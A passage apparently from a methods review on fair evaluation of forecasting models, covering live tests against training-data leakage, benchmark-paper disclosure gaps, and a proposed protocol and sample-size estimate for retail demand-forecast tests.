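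Models can join a live test at different times, and a late entrant might have been trained on the answers to earlier rounds. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) therefore scores each model only on values released after it joined. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) recommends a weaker safeguard, testing each model on tasks dated after its knowledge cutoff. This keeps the answers out of the model's training data, but the tester already knows the outcomes and could still adjust the method to fit them. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) makes this distinction for its own test and describes a log in which a scheduled program records new forecasts before most of the outcomes occur.

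A drop in accuracy on newer data does not prove that earlier scores came from leaks, because some periods are harder to forecast than others. In the rainfall study, records from after June 2024 were easier to forecast than older ones, by about twice the effect the team was trying to measure. Testers should therefore run simple numerical baselines on the same dates to show how much of a change in accuracy comes from the period itself.

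### What benchmark papers leave out

Forecasts also need enough documentation for others to repeat them. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) scored eight agent benchmark papers and four older language-model benchmark papers 0, 0.5 or 1 on how well they disclosed each of five items: the exact benchmark version, the software around the model, the model settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older papers 0.66.

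None of the eight agent papers reported how many tokens or how much time or money it took to run the models, and none fully specified the software environment. Those details can change a result. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began the audit after they found two scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on the same programming benchmark and could not explain the difference.

The audit is a pilot by a single scorer, and none of its twelve papers is about forecasting, but similar gaps exist in forecasting. GIFT-Eval doesn't record how much history each model received or how many samples it drew. When Sikder and Pillutla ran Toto with one sample per series, its error differed from the published figure by 5.5%. When they used the median of 256 samples, as in the reference code, the error matched to within 0.02%.

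### A live test for demand forecasts

TS-Arena's procedure would also suit a retailer, since a 28-day forecast is ready to score within a month. A trustworthy test would work as follows:

1. **Lock the forecasts.** Each method submits its forecasts before the first day of sales. The organiser stores them with a copy of the inputs available at that time, such as planned prices, promotions and the weather forecast.
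2. **Give every method the same information.** The entrants include seasonal naive, exponential smoothing, tuned boosted trees and a foundation model as well as the language models and agents. If an agent can search the news, a second version without search shows what the searching adds.
3. **Cover the whole range of products.** The organiser draws items at random from fast sellers, slow sellers, promoted lines and new products, and includes store totals. It also marks every stockout.
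4. **Score what the shop uses.** The organiser reports squared error, pinball loss at the quantile that sets the order, and coverage. If a method returns no usable forecast, seasonal naive's score takes its place, as in fev-bench.
5. **Publish the details.** These include the model version, run date, prompt, tools, length of history, number of samples, failures, tokens and cost.

The test also has to run long enough. Suppose one method's error is 3% lower on average, and the weekly difference between the methods has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If the weeks are independent, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level is

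$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8 \times 8}{3}\right)^2 \approx 56$$

That is more than a year. Adding thousands of items from the same chain would shorten it only a little, because a heatwave or a holiday affects them all at once. Adding retailers in other regions would help more.
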